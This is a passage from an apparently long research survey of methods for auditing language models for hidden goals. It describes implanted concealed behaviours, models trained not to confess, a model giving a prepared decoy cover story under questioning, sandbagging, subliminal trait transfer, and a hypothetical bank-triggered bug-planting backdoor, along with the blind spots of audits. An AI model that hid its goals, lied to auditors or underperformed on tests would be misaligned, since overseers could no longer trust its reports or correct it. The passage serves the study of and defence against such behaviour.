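A single confession is weak evidence, because a normal model sometimes confesses too. About 9% of the original model's answers counted as confessions to a secret wish to make users emotionally attached, one of the AuditBench behaviours, so we would expect four or five such confessions in 50 answers from a normal model. The AuditBench models trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to confess admitted their behaviours in 22% of answers on average, or 11 in 50. If the answers are independent, a normal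 model with a 9% rate would give 11 or more confessions in about one of every 230 sets of 50 answers.

More answers also help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a random selection of answers from one of these AuditBench models, each to a different question, and asked it to describe the hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. With three answers, it identified at least the right topic 38% of the time. With 20, it did so 80% of the time. The exact behaviour was harder to pin down, and even 50 answers were enough only 62% of the time. (Students trained on these models' answers confessed more readily than the models themselves.)

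A real behaviour tends to come up in answers to unrelated questions, while the details of an invented one often follow from the wording of the question. But a model can also describe an invented behaviour consistently. When the auditor received 50 answers from the original Llama, it correctly concluded only 8% of the time that there was no hidden behaviour. When it was wrong, it had usually accepted the story about user engagement. Under two milder system prompts, it was right about half the time. Consistency is good evidence only when the goal is specific, the questions didn't suggest it, and a reference model's answers under the same prompt don't describe it too.

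A model can also repeat a prepared lie. Li, Phuong and Tan questioned GPT-4.1 ten times about each task and accepted a detail if it appeared in at least half of the interrogations, which filters out random inventions. But in one version of the experiment, they gave the model a harmless decoy objective it could use as a cover story. When they inserted an earlier admission into the conversation to prompt a confession, the model gave the decoy 72% of the time on one task. An auditor who trusted the majority would have accepted it. To catch this, the auditor has to check on fresh prompts whether the model acts on the goal it confessed to.

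Someone who can fine-tune the model can train it to be honest about its mistakes before questioning it. Li, Phuong and Tan trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples of admitting or correctly denying factual mistakes, none of which mentioned hidden objectives. Afterwards, the model almost always admitted to having a secret objective when it had one, and falsely claimed one at most 1% of the time. The interrogations recovered 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. They worked best when they began with a multiple-choice question and moved to more open ones, because the model tended to build on its first honest answer.

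### How realistic implanted behaviours are

Auditors ultimately want to find goals that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that AuditBench models may be easier to audit than models with such goals, because training on a narrow set of examples changes a small and recognisable part of a model. A goal that develops gradually during ordinary training might leave more diffuse traces.

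Implanting a flaw can also make it harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it and left no plan for an auditor to read. A model whose own reasoning led it to do badly on a test might reveal that reasoning, or it might adapt to the audit.

Implanted behaviours also vary in strength. If a model barely displays its behaviour, an audit that finds nothing may not have missed much. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used seven of the smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, and chose them by how clearly each displayed its behaviour compared with the original Qwen model. The success rates above come from the Llama versions, which all displayed their behaviours more strongly than the original Llama model.

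AuditBench also contained an unintended flaw. A scan of 11,060 audit transcripts revealed that KTO models sometimes continued past the end of their answers and wrote the user's next message. The flaw was easy to spot once someone looked. Sheshadri and colleagues traced it to a mistake in the training data, corrected the mistake and retrained the models.

Other unplanned behaviours are harder to trigger. Google's Gemma 3 27B expresses apparent distress, but only after several turns of conversation. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it can't run. A large-scale automated search found prompts that triggered this, but Kane and colleagues later saw no sign of it with their own test prompts. The same search found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

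These are habits rather than goals, and neither model shows signs of trying to hide them. A model that recognised an audit and deliberately behaved well would be much harder to expose. Prasanna and colleagues note that no existing test model does this reliably, so nobody has yet measured how well wide questioning would work on such a model.

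## Comparing a model with a reference or a student

Most answers from a model with a concealed goal look ordinary, because the training that gave it the goal changed little else. Its grammar, factual knowledge and tone come from earlier training. An auditor who has a copy of the model from before the suspect training can use it as a reference model. Subtracting the reference model's next-token scores from the suspect model's removes what the two share and leaves the effect of the later training.

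Suppose a developer trains a model on false claims about chocolate. After "The weather today is", the original model gives "sunny" a logit of 12 and "chocolate" a logit of 1, and the retrained model gives them 12 and 3. If "sunny" has nearly all the probability, the probability of "chocolate" rises from about 2 in 100,000 to 12 in 100,000. An auditor would need roughly 8,000 continuations from the retrained model to see "chocolate" once, and dozens of likelier words may still rank above it in that model's list of logits. If the auditor subtracts the original model's logits from the retrained model's, "chocolate" ranks near the top, because its logit has risen by 2 and the logit for "sunny" hasn't changed.

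### From logit differences to a hypothesis

The method in *Diff Mining* applies this subtraction to text that has nothing to do with the suspected behaviour. The auditor takes about 1,000 random web pages and runs both models on the first 30 token positions of each, which gives 30,000 contexts. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary and every context $x$, the auditor computes

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{B}}(x),$$

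where $\ell_{\text{FT}}$ is the logit from the fine-tuned model and $\ell_{\text{B}}$ the logit from the original. In each context the auditor keeps the 100 tokens that rose the most, then counts how often each token made the cut across all the contexts. The 100 tokens with the highest counts form the model's fingerprint. (Logprobs would serve as well as logits here. They shift all the differences in one context by the same amount, so the order stays the same.)

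In the paper's tests, an agent based on GPT-5 turned the list of words into a hypothesis by questioning both models and writing a description of what the fine-tuning had been for. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5.

The hardest test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to hide these beliefs. A single pass over random web pages revealed tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, and other reference texts revealed more.

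| Text given to both models | Token | Contexts in which it was among the 100 biggest risers | Matching belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Kotlin | 14.9% | They penalise nullable types in Kotlin code |
| Web pages | chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes that include chocolate |
| Web pages | atomic | 11.5% | They like to see an element's atomic number in brackets |
| Multilingual text | color | 16.8% | They prefer Spanish answers that contain a colour word |
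| School mathematics | odds | 14.5% | They like probabilities written as odds |

If the changes were random, any one token would be among the 100 biggest risers in about 0.08% of contexts. But the list also contains noise, since words such as "for", "in" and "to" appeared on it in 7% to 8% of the web contexts, not far behind "chocolate". The researchers also had the full list of beliefs when they matched tokens to beliefs. An auditor without that list who saw "Kotlin" would know which programming language to ask about, but would still have to find out that nullable types were the problem.

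When a developer has trained a model on several subjects, a single list mixes them. The paper's remedy is non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table of differences (one row per context, one column per token) as a sum of a few topics. Each topic is a group of tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and Python comments, one topic was mostly baking words and another mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the invented training documents. That topic reflects how the developers formatted their data and is not evidence of what the model believes.

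*Diff Mining* mainly compares its method with the Activation Difference Lens, a method from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that reads activations. The lens averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 random texts, then translates the average into words. It also adds the average back into the fine-tuned model's activations, which makes the model write text much like its training data. Agents with these results were more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only ask questions, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

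The traces were clear partly because the fine-tuning was narrow. When the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, most of the trace disappeared, and they warn that test models made by narrow training may be poor stand-ins for real ones. *Diff Mining* repeated the mixing experiment on a small Qwen model trained on false baking facts, adding up to twice as much ordinary text as baking text. At every mixture, logit differences gave more relevant tokens than the activation method, and agents that used them scored higher. This is probably because averaging activations needs one strong signal, while counting can pick up small, steady rises among words that the model almost never writes. But two to one is still mild dilution, and a new release of a commercial model usually differs from the last one in many ways.

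The method requires a logit for every token from both models, but not their weights or activations. The simple version also requires the models to share a tokenizer. An interface that returns only 20 logprobs omits nearly all the tokens that matter here, so in practice the method is for providers and anyone who studies open models.

### Reading paired answers

An auditor with text-only access can still compare two models by giving both the same prompts and having another language model read the answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two ways of doing this on 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model lists the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt, and a program groups similar differences and summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives more harmful advice". The second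 runs all the answers through a separate reader model and uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

The researchers then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of pairs in which a judge model detects the kind of difference the hypothesis describes. Accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the difference is in the predicted direction.

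On a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice. The hypothesis about harmful advice was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of 500 pairs (3.4%). Only the language-model reader detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The autoencoder found finance-specific habits, such as favoring aggressive growth strategies. But it described the harmful advice as greater use of connecting words like "as" and "or" in sentences that encourage harm, and an auditor reading that description might well have missed the problem.

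Neither method detected that a Gemma model had been trained to assume its user was a woman. Both instead found shorter answers, less detail and occasional repetition, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never stated the assumption in the sample, and that few of the prompts could have brought it out. The autoencoder method also produced more differences that the judge could not confirm even in the answers they were based on.

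The same procedure works on commercial models. It revealed differences between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that Google had not documented. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's, and the use of mathematical notation roughly doubled. The changes are harmless, but the researchers had not specified them in advance for either method.

Paired reading gives whole sentences rather than the single words that logit differences give, and it needs much less access to the models. But it can only reveal what a reader can see in the answers. The hidden assumption about gender illustrates this limit, and answers can also carry information that no reader would notice.

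### Subliminal learning

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from outputs that neither mention nor show it, which they called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, they use a system prompt to tell the teacher to love owls. They then ask it to continue sequences of numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else. They fine-tune a copy of the same model, without the system prompt, on the remaining replies. When they ask the copy for its favourite animal, it answers "owl" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

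The effect can be large. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on 100,000 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. The students named a cat as an animal they loved in 42% of answers, compared with 8% for the original model. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, also passed on animal preferences through lists of minerals, worked mathematics problems and news summaries, though unevenly. With the summaries, a preference for whales transferred at close to 100% and a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

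A short calculation suggests why the subject of the data matters so little. Let the teacher and student start from the same weights, and let $\Delta$ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first step points along $J^\top J\Delta$. Comparing that step with the teacher's own change gives

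$$\Delta \cdot (J^\top J \Delta) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

So the student's first step never moves it in a direction opposed to the teacher's change, whatever the input is about, though the step may be at a right angle to that change. The result covers only one small step and doesn't establish how much of the trait the student will acquire.

The argument depends on the shared starting point. If the student begins from other weights, the gap between its outputs and the teacher's mostly reflects that difference, and training it to match the teacher need not move it towards the trait. In a small demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained an image network, the teacher, to recognise handwritten digits. A student with the same starting weights learned only to match some of the teacher's spare outputs, unrelated to digits, on images of random noise, yet it could then recognise digits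 well above chance. Madl (2026) repeated this experiment in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* and found that a student with different starting weights stayed at chance.

The rule has exceptions in language models. Prasanna and colleagues trained a Llama model on a Qwen model's answers to chat prompts and mathematics problems, after removing every answer that mentioned the Qwen model's favourite animal. The Llama model's stated preference for that animal still rose from about 1% to 34%. They suspect that the preference transferred between model families because it is simpler than the behaviours that don't.

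A student may also pick up only the subject of its teacher's preference, and not whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats, and these students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, nearly as often as students of a teacher that loved cats. But when the teacher hated owls or the colour crimson, its students hardly ever named them as favourites. An auditor who finds that a student is preoccupied with a subject therefore can't yet tell whether its teacher loved or hated it.

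### Where the signal lies

Researchers disagree about which part of the data carries the trait. One explanation is based on the softmax bottleneck. Tens of thousands of tokens share a few thousand dimensions in the output layer, so their rows overlap and raising one token's logit raises others. Amir Zur and colleagues found that making "owl" more likely also made the number "087" more likely, and that putting "087" in a prompt could make a model favour owls. They call such tokens entangled.

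Simon Schrodi and colleagues point instead to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens. When the researchers left those positions out of the student's training, most of the transfer disappeared. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a third account, in which the student learns a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. In this account, a system prompt about owls acts much like such a vector, and the student's training reproduces it. In the paper's experiments, students of a steered teacher always learned the vector, even when their answers showed no sign of the preference.

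Madl tested the first account by removing the entanglement. The teacher was a copy of the small open model Pythia-410M, fine-tuned to favour one token, such as "seven". The student learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text, but the comparison left out "seven", so training never directly rewarded that word. The student's probability of writing "seven" after neutral prompts nevertheless rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5.

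The words that rose with "seven" were "six", "eight" and "nine", whose rows in the output layer point in nearly the same direction. Suppose the row for "eight" is (1, 0) and the row for "seven" is (0.8, 0.6). If training moves the hidden state by (2, 0), the logit of "eight" rises by 2 and that of "seven" by 1.6, even though training didn't target "seven". If we remove the part of the "seven" row that overlaps with the "eight" row, leaving (0, 0.6), the same movement no longer changes the logit of "seven".

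Madl made this edit in the student's output layer, using the closest neighbours of the favoured token. The leaked probability fell from about 0.5 to below 0.001. The student could still learn the preference when the token stayed in its training, and it predicted ordinary text as well as before. Removing an equally large but random part of the row had no effect.

The edit also shortens the row, which could have weakened the token for reasons unrelated to entanglement. A second experiment avoids this problem by leaving the weights unchanged and dropping neighbours from the training comparison. The leak fell from 0.49 to 0.33 without the 5 closest neighbours, to 0.21 without the closest 20, and to 0.03 without the closest 100. Dropping the same numbers of random tokens of similar frequency left the leak at 0.49.

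This is strong evidence about a favoured word that the student never trains on directly, but weaker evidence about owls and number sequences. When Madl installed a favourite digit and trained students on number sequences, the leak was only 0.017. Removing the entanglement still eliminated the leak, but Madl doesn't claim that entanglement carries most of the signal in that setting, and divergence tokens may matter more. The accounts also overlap. In the experiment with masked tokens, a single direction in the hidden state explained more than 99% of the variation in how far each token's logit rose, so a steering vector and entangled tokens can be two descriptions of the same thing.

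A behaviour that isn't tied to a particular word transfers differently. Madl also trained students of a sycophantic teacher while hiding the words that mark agreement and correction. The students acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy. Most of it came through the layers below the output layer, so editing the output layer does not remedy this kind of transfer. It also passed all four audits Madl tried.

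### Finding an unknown trait from the data

All these experiments begin with a trait that the researchers chose. Someone who has only a pile of suspicious number sequences doesn't know whether to ask about owls or politics. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* approaches this as a search for the teacher's system prompt. Let $s^*$ be that prompt and $s$ a guess. The average loss, which measures how badly the base model predicts the data when it has the prompt $s$, is

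$$L(s) = H(p_{s^*}) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_{s^*} \,\|\, p_s).$$

The first term is the unpredictability of the teacher's answers, which is the same for every guessed prompt. The second, the KL divergence, is zero when the guessed and true prompts produce the same distribution and positive otherwise. So with enough data, the true prompt fits at least as well as any other, and under mild conditions it fits better than all others.

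Nobody can try every prompt, so the paper's method, SALVE, first replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them until the base model predicts the data as well as possible. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt and builds the reply one sentence at a time, keeping the versions that best predict the data at each step.

SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, using 10,000 number sequences from each of four teacher models prompted to love a particular animal. One teacher's prompt began "You love cats", and SALVE returned a description of an enthusiastic assistant with "a profound love for cats". Most standard prompt-search methods never named the animal. One of them found gibberish strings that closed well over half the gap in loss between an empty prompt and the true one, compared with about three quarters for SALVE, so a good fit doesn't guarantee a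 readable explanation.

SALVE also recovered the animal from some datasets that had not changed a student's preferences. When the researchers trained the student differently, for instance by tuning only its input embeddings, the preference appeared. A student that shows no trait is therefore poor evidence that the data don't carry one.

Egan and colleagues use several datasets instead of one. Their method, STIFLE, assumes that a single teacher has produced data for many different tasks. They fine-tune the same base model separately on each dataset and compare the resulting changes in the weights. The trait should push every update by about the same amount, while useful skills vary from task to task. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average update and $S$ the matrix of variances and covariances across the datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

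$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta.$$

When the directions vary independently, this divides each direction's average by its variance. If the trait contributes 1 on average with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a skill contributes 5 with a standard deviation of 3, the skill is the larger part of the plain average. But dividing by the variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill.

Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from nine datasets and removed it from a student trained on a tenth. This removed the student's animal preference without hurting its performance on its task. To find out what the direction represented, they moved the weights far along it, and the model began mentioning the animal in reply to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. However, STIFLE returns a direction even when there is no trait to find. The tests covered only animal preferences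 in one 7-billion-parameter model and used the same system prompt for every dataset. A trait that appears in only some tasks would violate the method's central assumption.

The student's weights can also be more informative than its answers. Amjith and colleagues measured how much of a student's weight change pointed along the direction that represents each of 12,688 English words. The trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. In most of the misses, the student's trait was cats and the top word was "kitten". When the researchers ranked 30 answers by each student's probabilities, the trait came first for at most 17 students, compared with 25 when they used the weights. Some word always ranks first, even for a student with no trait, so the researchers needed ten neutral students as references to tell whether the top word reflected a real trait or chance.

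All three methods need the weights of the base model, and none of the tests involved a teacher that was trying to hide anything.

### Questioning a student instead of its teacher

Subliminal learning is usually a danger, but an auditor could use it. If a model conceals a goal well, the auditor can train a student on the model's everyday answers and then question the student, which may learn the goal before it learns to hide it. Prasanna and colleagues call this method Distillation for Incrimination.

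Their 14 teachers were AuditBench's document-trained models, in the versions that also had SFT to keep them from confessing. The researchers collected each teacher's answers to ordinary chat prompts that were not written to bring out the behaviour. The student was the original Llama 3.3 70B, from which all the teachers were trained. It learned to match the teacher's 20 largest next-token probabilities at each position, which carry more information than the chosen words alone.

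They then asked teachers and students the same 50 questions as in the earlier confession tests, and sampled four answers to each. A judge that knew the behaviour counted confessions. The first and last columns of figures show the average results under three system prompts.

| System prompt during questioning | Teachers | Teachers, expected best of 35 tries | Students, best of 35 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
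| Gives the model a name and nothing else | 4.4% | 6.1% | 16.1% |
| Mentions a secret goal and asks for openness | 6.9% | 9.5% | 40.2% |
| Forbids the model to deny having a goal | 21.8% | 26.3% | 64.7% |

Each student's figure is the highest rate among 35 versions saved during training, while each teacher's comes from a single evaluation. Taking the highest of 35 noisy results would raise any model's score, so the researchers simulated giving the teachers the same advantage. The middle column shows that this advantage explains only a small part of the difference.

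The reason for looking at peaks was that, for some behaviours, confessions rose early in the student's training and then fell, which fits the idea that students learn the behaviour first and the concealment later. The fall largely disappeared when the teachers had never been trained against confessing. But relying on peaks means a real auditor would have to question every saved version of the student, without a judge who knows which confessions are true.

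A blind auditor, one that isn't told the behaviour, gives a better idea of what the confessions are worth. The researchers repeated the Claude Sonnet 4.5 test described earlier on the students' answers. Under the strictest prompt, three answers were enough to get at least the topic right in 78% of draws from students, compared with 38% from teachers. With 20 answers the gap narrowed to 87% against 80%. For the exact behaviour the order reversed, and 50 answers sufficed in 49% of draws from students and 62% from teachers. Students of the animal-welfare model, for example, readily described their concern for animals but tended to leave out that they would withhold information from people who might harm them. (The auditor saw each student at its peak, which the researchers had found using the true behaviour, so these results are somewhat flattering.)

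To check whether distillation itself could produce confessions, the researchers repeated the process with a teacher that had no implanted behaviour and scored its student against all 14 descriptions. For 12 of them, the student's peak confession rate was at most 1.5%. For the other two, a wish to make users emotionally attached and a habit of self-promotion, it was 16.5%. Students of the teachers with those behaviours reached 100% and 97%. The original Llama produced similar stories before any distillation, so the strict prompt was mainly responsible for them.

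That control is reassuring about specific confessions, but less so about the audit as a whole. Given 50 answers from the student of the harmless teacher, the blind auditor correctly reported no hidden behaviour in only 18% of draws. In the other draws, it usually accepted the familiar story about user engagement. An auditor therefore needs to compare the suspect's student with a control student like this one.

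Two results suggest that the students' confessions did not come mainly from seeing the teachers' behaviours in the training answers. The teachers varied widely in how often they displayed these behaviours. The flattering model flattered in more than 80% of its answers, while the model that is kind to Anthropic researchers showed its bias in about 0.01%. The researchers removed every answer that a grader had flagged and trained new students on the text alone, since the probabilities might have carried traces of the removed behaviour. These students confessed about as often as students trained on the unfiltered text. Another teacher becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on, which the training data could hardly have shown because every example was a single exchange. Its student still described the escalation in over 80% of answers under the strictest prompt, compared with 22.5% for the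 teacher.

Text alone gave lower confession rates than probabilities, especially for behaviours that rarely appeared in the answers. An auditor without access to logprobs would probably get a weaker result than the main one.

The method worked much less well in two settings. When the student was Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different base model, the average peak under the strictest prompt was 18%, below the teachers' own 22%. Llama 3.1 70B, which shares the teachers' pretrained base but not their later training, reached 63%. So the student seems to need the same pretrained base as the teacher, though it doesn't have to be the teacher's exact predecessor. For a closed commercial model, only the provider has that base.

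The approach also worked poorly on teachers that had been trained against confessing with KTO, the stronger training method in AuditBench. These teachers confessed in 0.3% of answers and their students in only 7%, and four of the 14 behaviours accounted for most of the increase. Prasanna and colleagues suspect that KTO removed much of the teachers' awareness of their behaviours, which would leave a student little to learn and report. They also don't expect the approach to work on a model that behaves badly only when a trigger is present. When they tried it on a model with such a backdoor, the student did not acquire the backdoor.

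## Judging what a clean sample shows

If an audit finds nothing wrong in thousands of answers, that clean sample limits how common a bad behaviour can be on prompts like those in the test. The limit is often too loose for a model with millions of users, and it doesn't apply to behaviour that depends on something the test left out.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $p$ of its answers. If an auditor collects $n$ independent answers, the chance that all of them are clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

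$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, 3,000 clean answers put the 95% upper bound on a behaviour's rate at about 1 in 1,000. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) does the same calculation in reverse. If one prompt in 1,000 sets off a behaviour, a tester needs 2,996 prompts for a 95% chance of including one that does, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

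Rates well below the bound remain quite possible. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 answers will contain no bad ones 74% of the time, yet ten million uses of the model will produce about 1,000. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean answers, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million. Even three million may be too few for a popular model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

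The answers also have to be independent. If 3,000 clean answers consist of 100 answers to each of 30 prompts, the bound on the share of prompts that reliably set off the behaviour is about 10%, because the auditor has tried only 30 prompts. The grader also has to recognise bad answers. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

Models that look safe in a small test often fail at rates too low for the test to detect. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any tricks to get around their safety training. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

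| Model | One answer at temperature zero | 10,000 answers at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged the answers, and some of the hits may be its mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests.

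### Forecasting from the worst prompts

A single try usually won't distinguish a prompt that draws a bad answer once in 10,000 tries from one that never does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt draws a bad answer. They used the highest probabilities in a small set of prompts to predict the highest in a much larger set.

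Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions and large $n$,

$$-\log(-\log Q(n)) \approx a + b\log n.$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log Q(n)$ by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. Then $-\log Q(n)$ has fallen from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. If the pattern continues, it falls to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then produce the behaviour in about 1.7% of answers, although an auditor who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have missed the behaviour.

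Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest values in each test set. For each of 19 dangerous substances, they had a version of Claude write 100,000 requests for instructions on making it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of set sizes and models, forecasts were this close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts' scores.

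For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This is quick to compute from logprobs but leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test, they drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. An outsider with text-only access could run the same test, but it took at least a million answers.

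The method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Small changes in wording can break that assumption. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, without trying to trick the model under test. One rewording raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so an unlucky test set can tilt it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the tested one.

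### Sampling from a less safe version

An auditor who wants the failure rate for one particular prompt can use importance sampling, which draws answers from a distribution where failures are common and then corrects for the difference. Angell and colleagues drew answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model writes the answer $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the less safe version does. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model's failure rate is

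$$\sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x).$$

The right-hand side averages over answers from the less safe version, counting each harmful answer as $p(x)/q(x)$, the importance weight, instead of 1. The estimate is correct on average as long as the less safe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers, and the less safe version gives the same harmful answers 2,000 times as often, or 20% of the time. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/2,000. In 500 answers from the less safe version, the auditor finds about 100 harmful ones, so the estimated failure rate of the original model is $100 \times \tfrac{1}{2000} \div 500$, or 1 in 10,000. If the 500 answers had come from the original model, the auditor would have found no harmful ones 95% of the time.

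Angell and colleagues made the less safe version with a steering vector, calculated from the average difference between the model's activations on unsafe and safe examples. They also tried switching back to the original model after the first few tokens, which keeps $p$ and $q$ close. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers, and 500 samples were enough for rates near 1 in 10,000. They also report much lower rates, but 10,000 ordinary answers are too few to check those.

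The weights are the weak point. An answer's weight is the product of a ratio for every token, so if the original model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% higher than the less safe version does, the weight is about 14,000. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the variance of the estimate into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right].$$

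Here $\mu$ is the true failure rate, $N$ is the number of answers, and $r$ is the less safe version's failure rate. The term $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two versions divide their probability among the harmful answers. In the example above, both versions divide it the same way, so $\chi^2$ is zero and the standard error is only 9% of the true rate.

Now suppose the original model has two ways of failing, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The less safe version fails in the first way 20% of the time and in the second way once in a million answers. Nearly every sample of 500 answers will contain only the first kind of failure, and the auditor will report about half the true rate. About one sample in 2,000 will contain the second kind, whose weight of 50 makes the estimate roughly 1,000 times too high. The estimates are right on average, but almost every individual estimate is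 wrong, and the auditor can't tell this from a typical sample. Yang and colleagues stress that an auditor can't tell from the weights in a sample whether it has missed some kinds of failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) likewise warns that estimates of very rare events can collapse to zero or be consistently too high or too low.

Yang and colleagues train the less safe version to fail more often while penalising it for moving too far from the original. They tested this on two fairly small models with events as rare as one in a billion. Most of the events were simple, such as a certain token appearing, because they could calculate the true rates of these separately. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, 128 answers per estimate after training were enough, on average, to get within a factor of about 16 of the true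 rate 95% of the time.

Liu and colleagues avoid the second model. Their method, Weighted Ensemble, generates many answers at once with the original model and pauses at intervals. At each pause, it copies partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the probability each one stands for so that the total stays the same. For example, a partial answer that stands for 1% of the probability might become ten copies that stand for 0.1% each. The estimate is correct on average however the method picks which answers to copy, but a poor choice wastes the effort.

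Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend a model's logits with those of a copy that has lost its tendency to refuse. They measure how often several blends comply with a harmful request, then extrapolate to the original model. On Qwen 3 4B, the method matched direct sampling at identifying the requests the model occasionally complied with, using up to 30 times fewer answers. It relies on the logarithm of the compliance rate falling in a straight line as the blend approaches the original. They observed this pattern but can't guarantee it for other models or behaviours.

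Forecasting from the worst prompts can work from text alone. The other methods need access that customers of a closed model don't have. Angell's and Yang's teams needed the model's weights, Liu's team used its activations to pick promising answers, and Pernice and Aranguri's method needs full logits from both models.

### A condition missing from the test

These estimates apply only to the prompts chosen. Suppose an unsafe copy of a safe model differs only in planting a bug in the code it writes when the prompt names a particular bank. If no test prompt names the bank, both models' answers come from the same distributions, so any rule the auditor uses to pass or fail a model will pass both equally often.

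Srivastava turns this argument into lower bounds on an auditor's error. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test prompts that meet the hidden condition, $\delta$ the share of prompts in real use that do, and $L$ the extra harm when a prompt meets it. A passive tester draws $m$ independent prompts from a fixed test distribution. The chance that none meets the condition is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, and in that case the tester can't tell two models apart whose true risks differ by $\delta L$. Whatever method the tester uses to estimate the risk, its average error on at least one of the two models is at least

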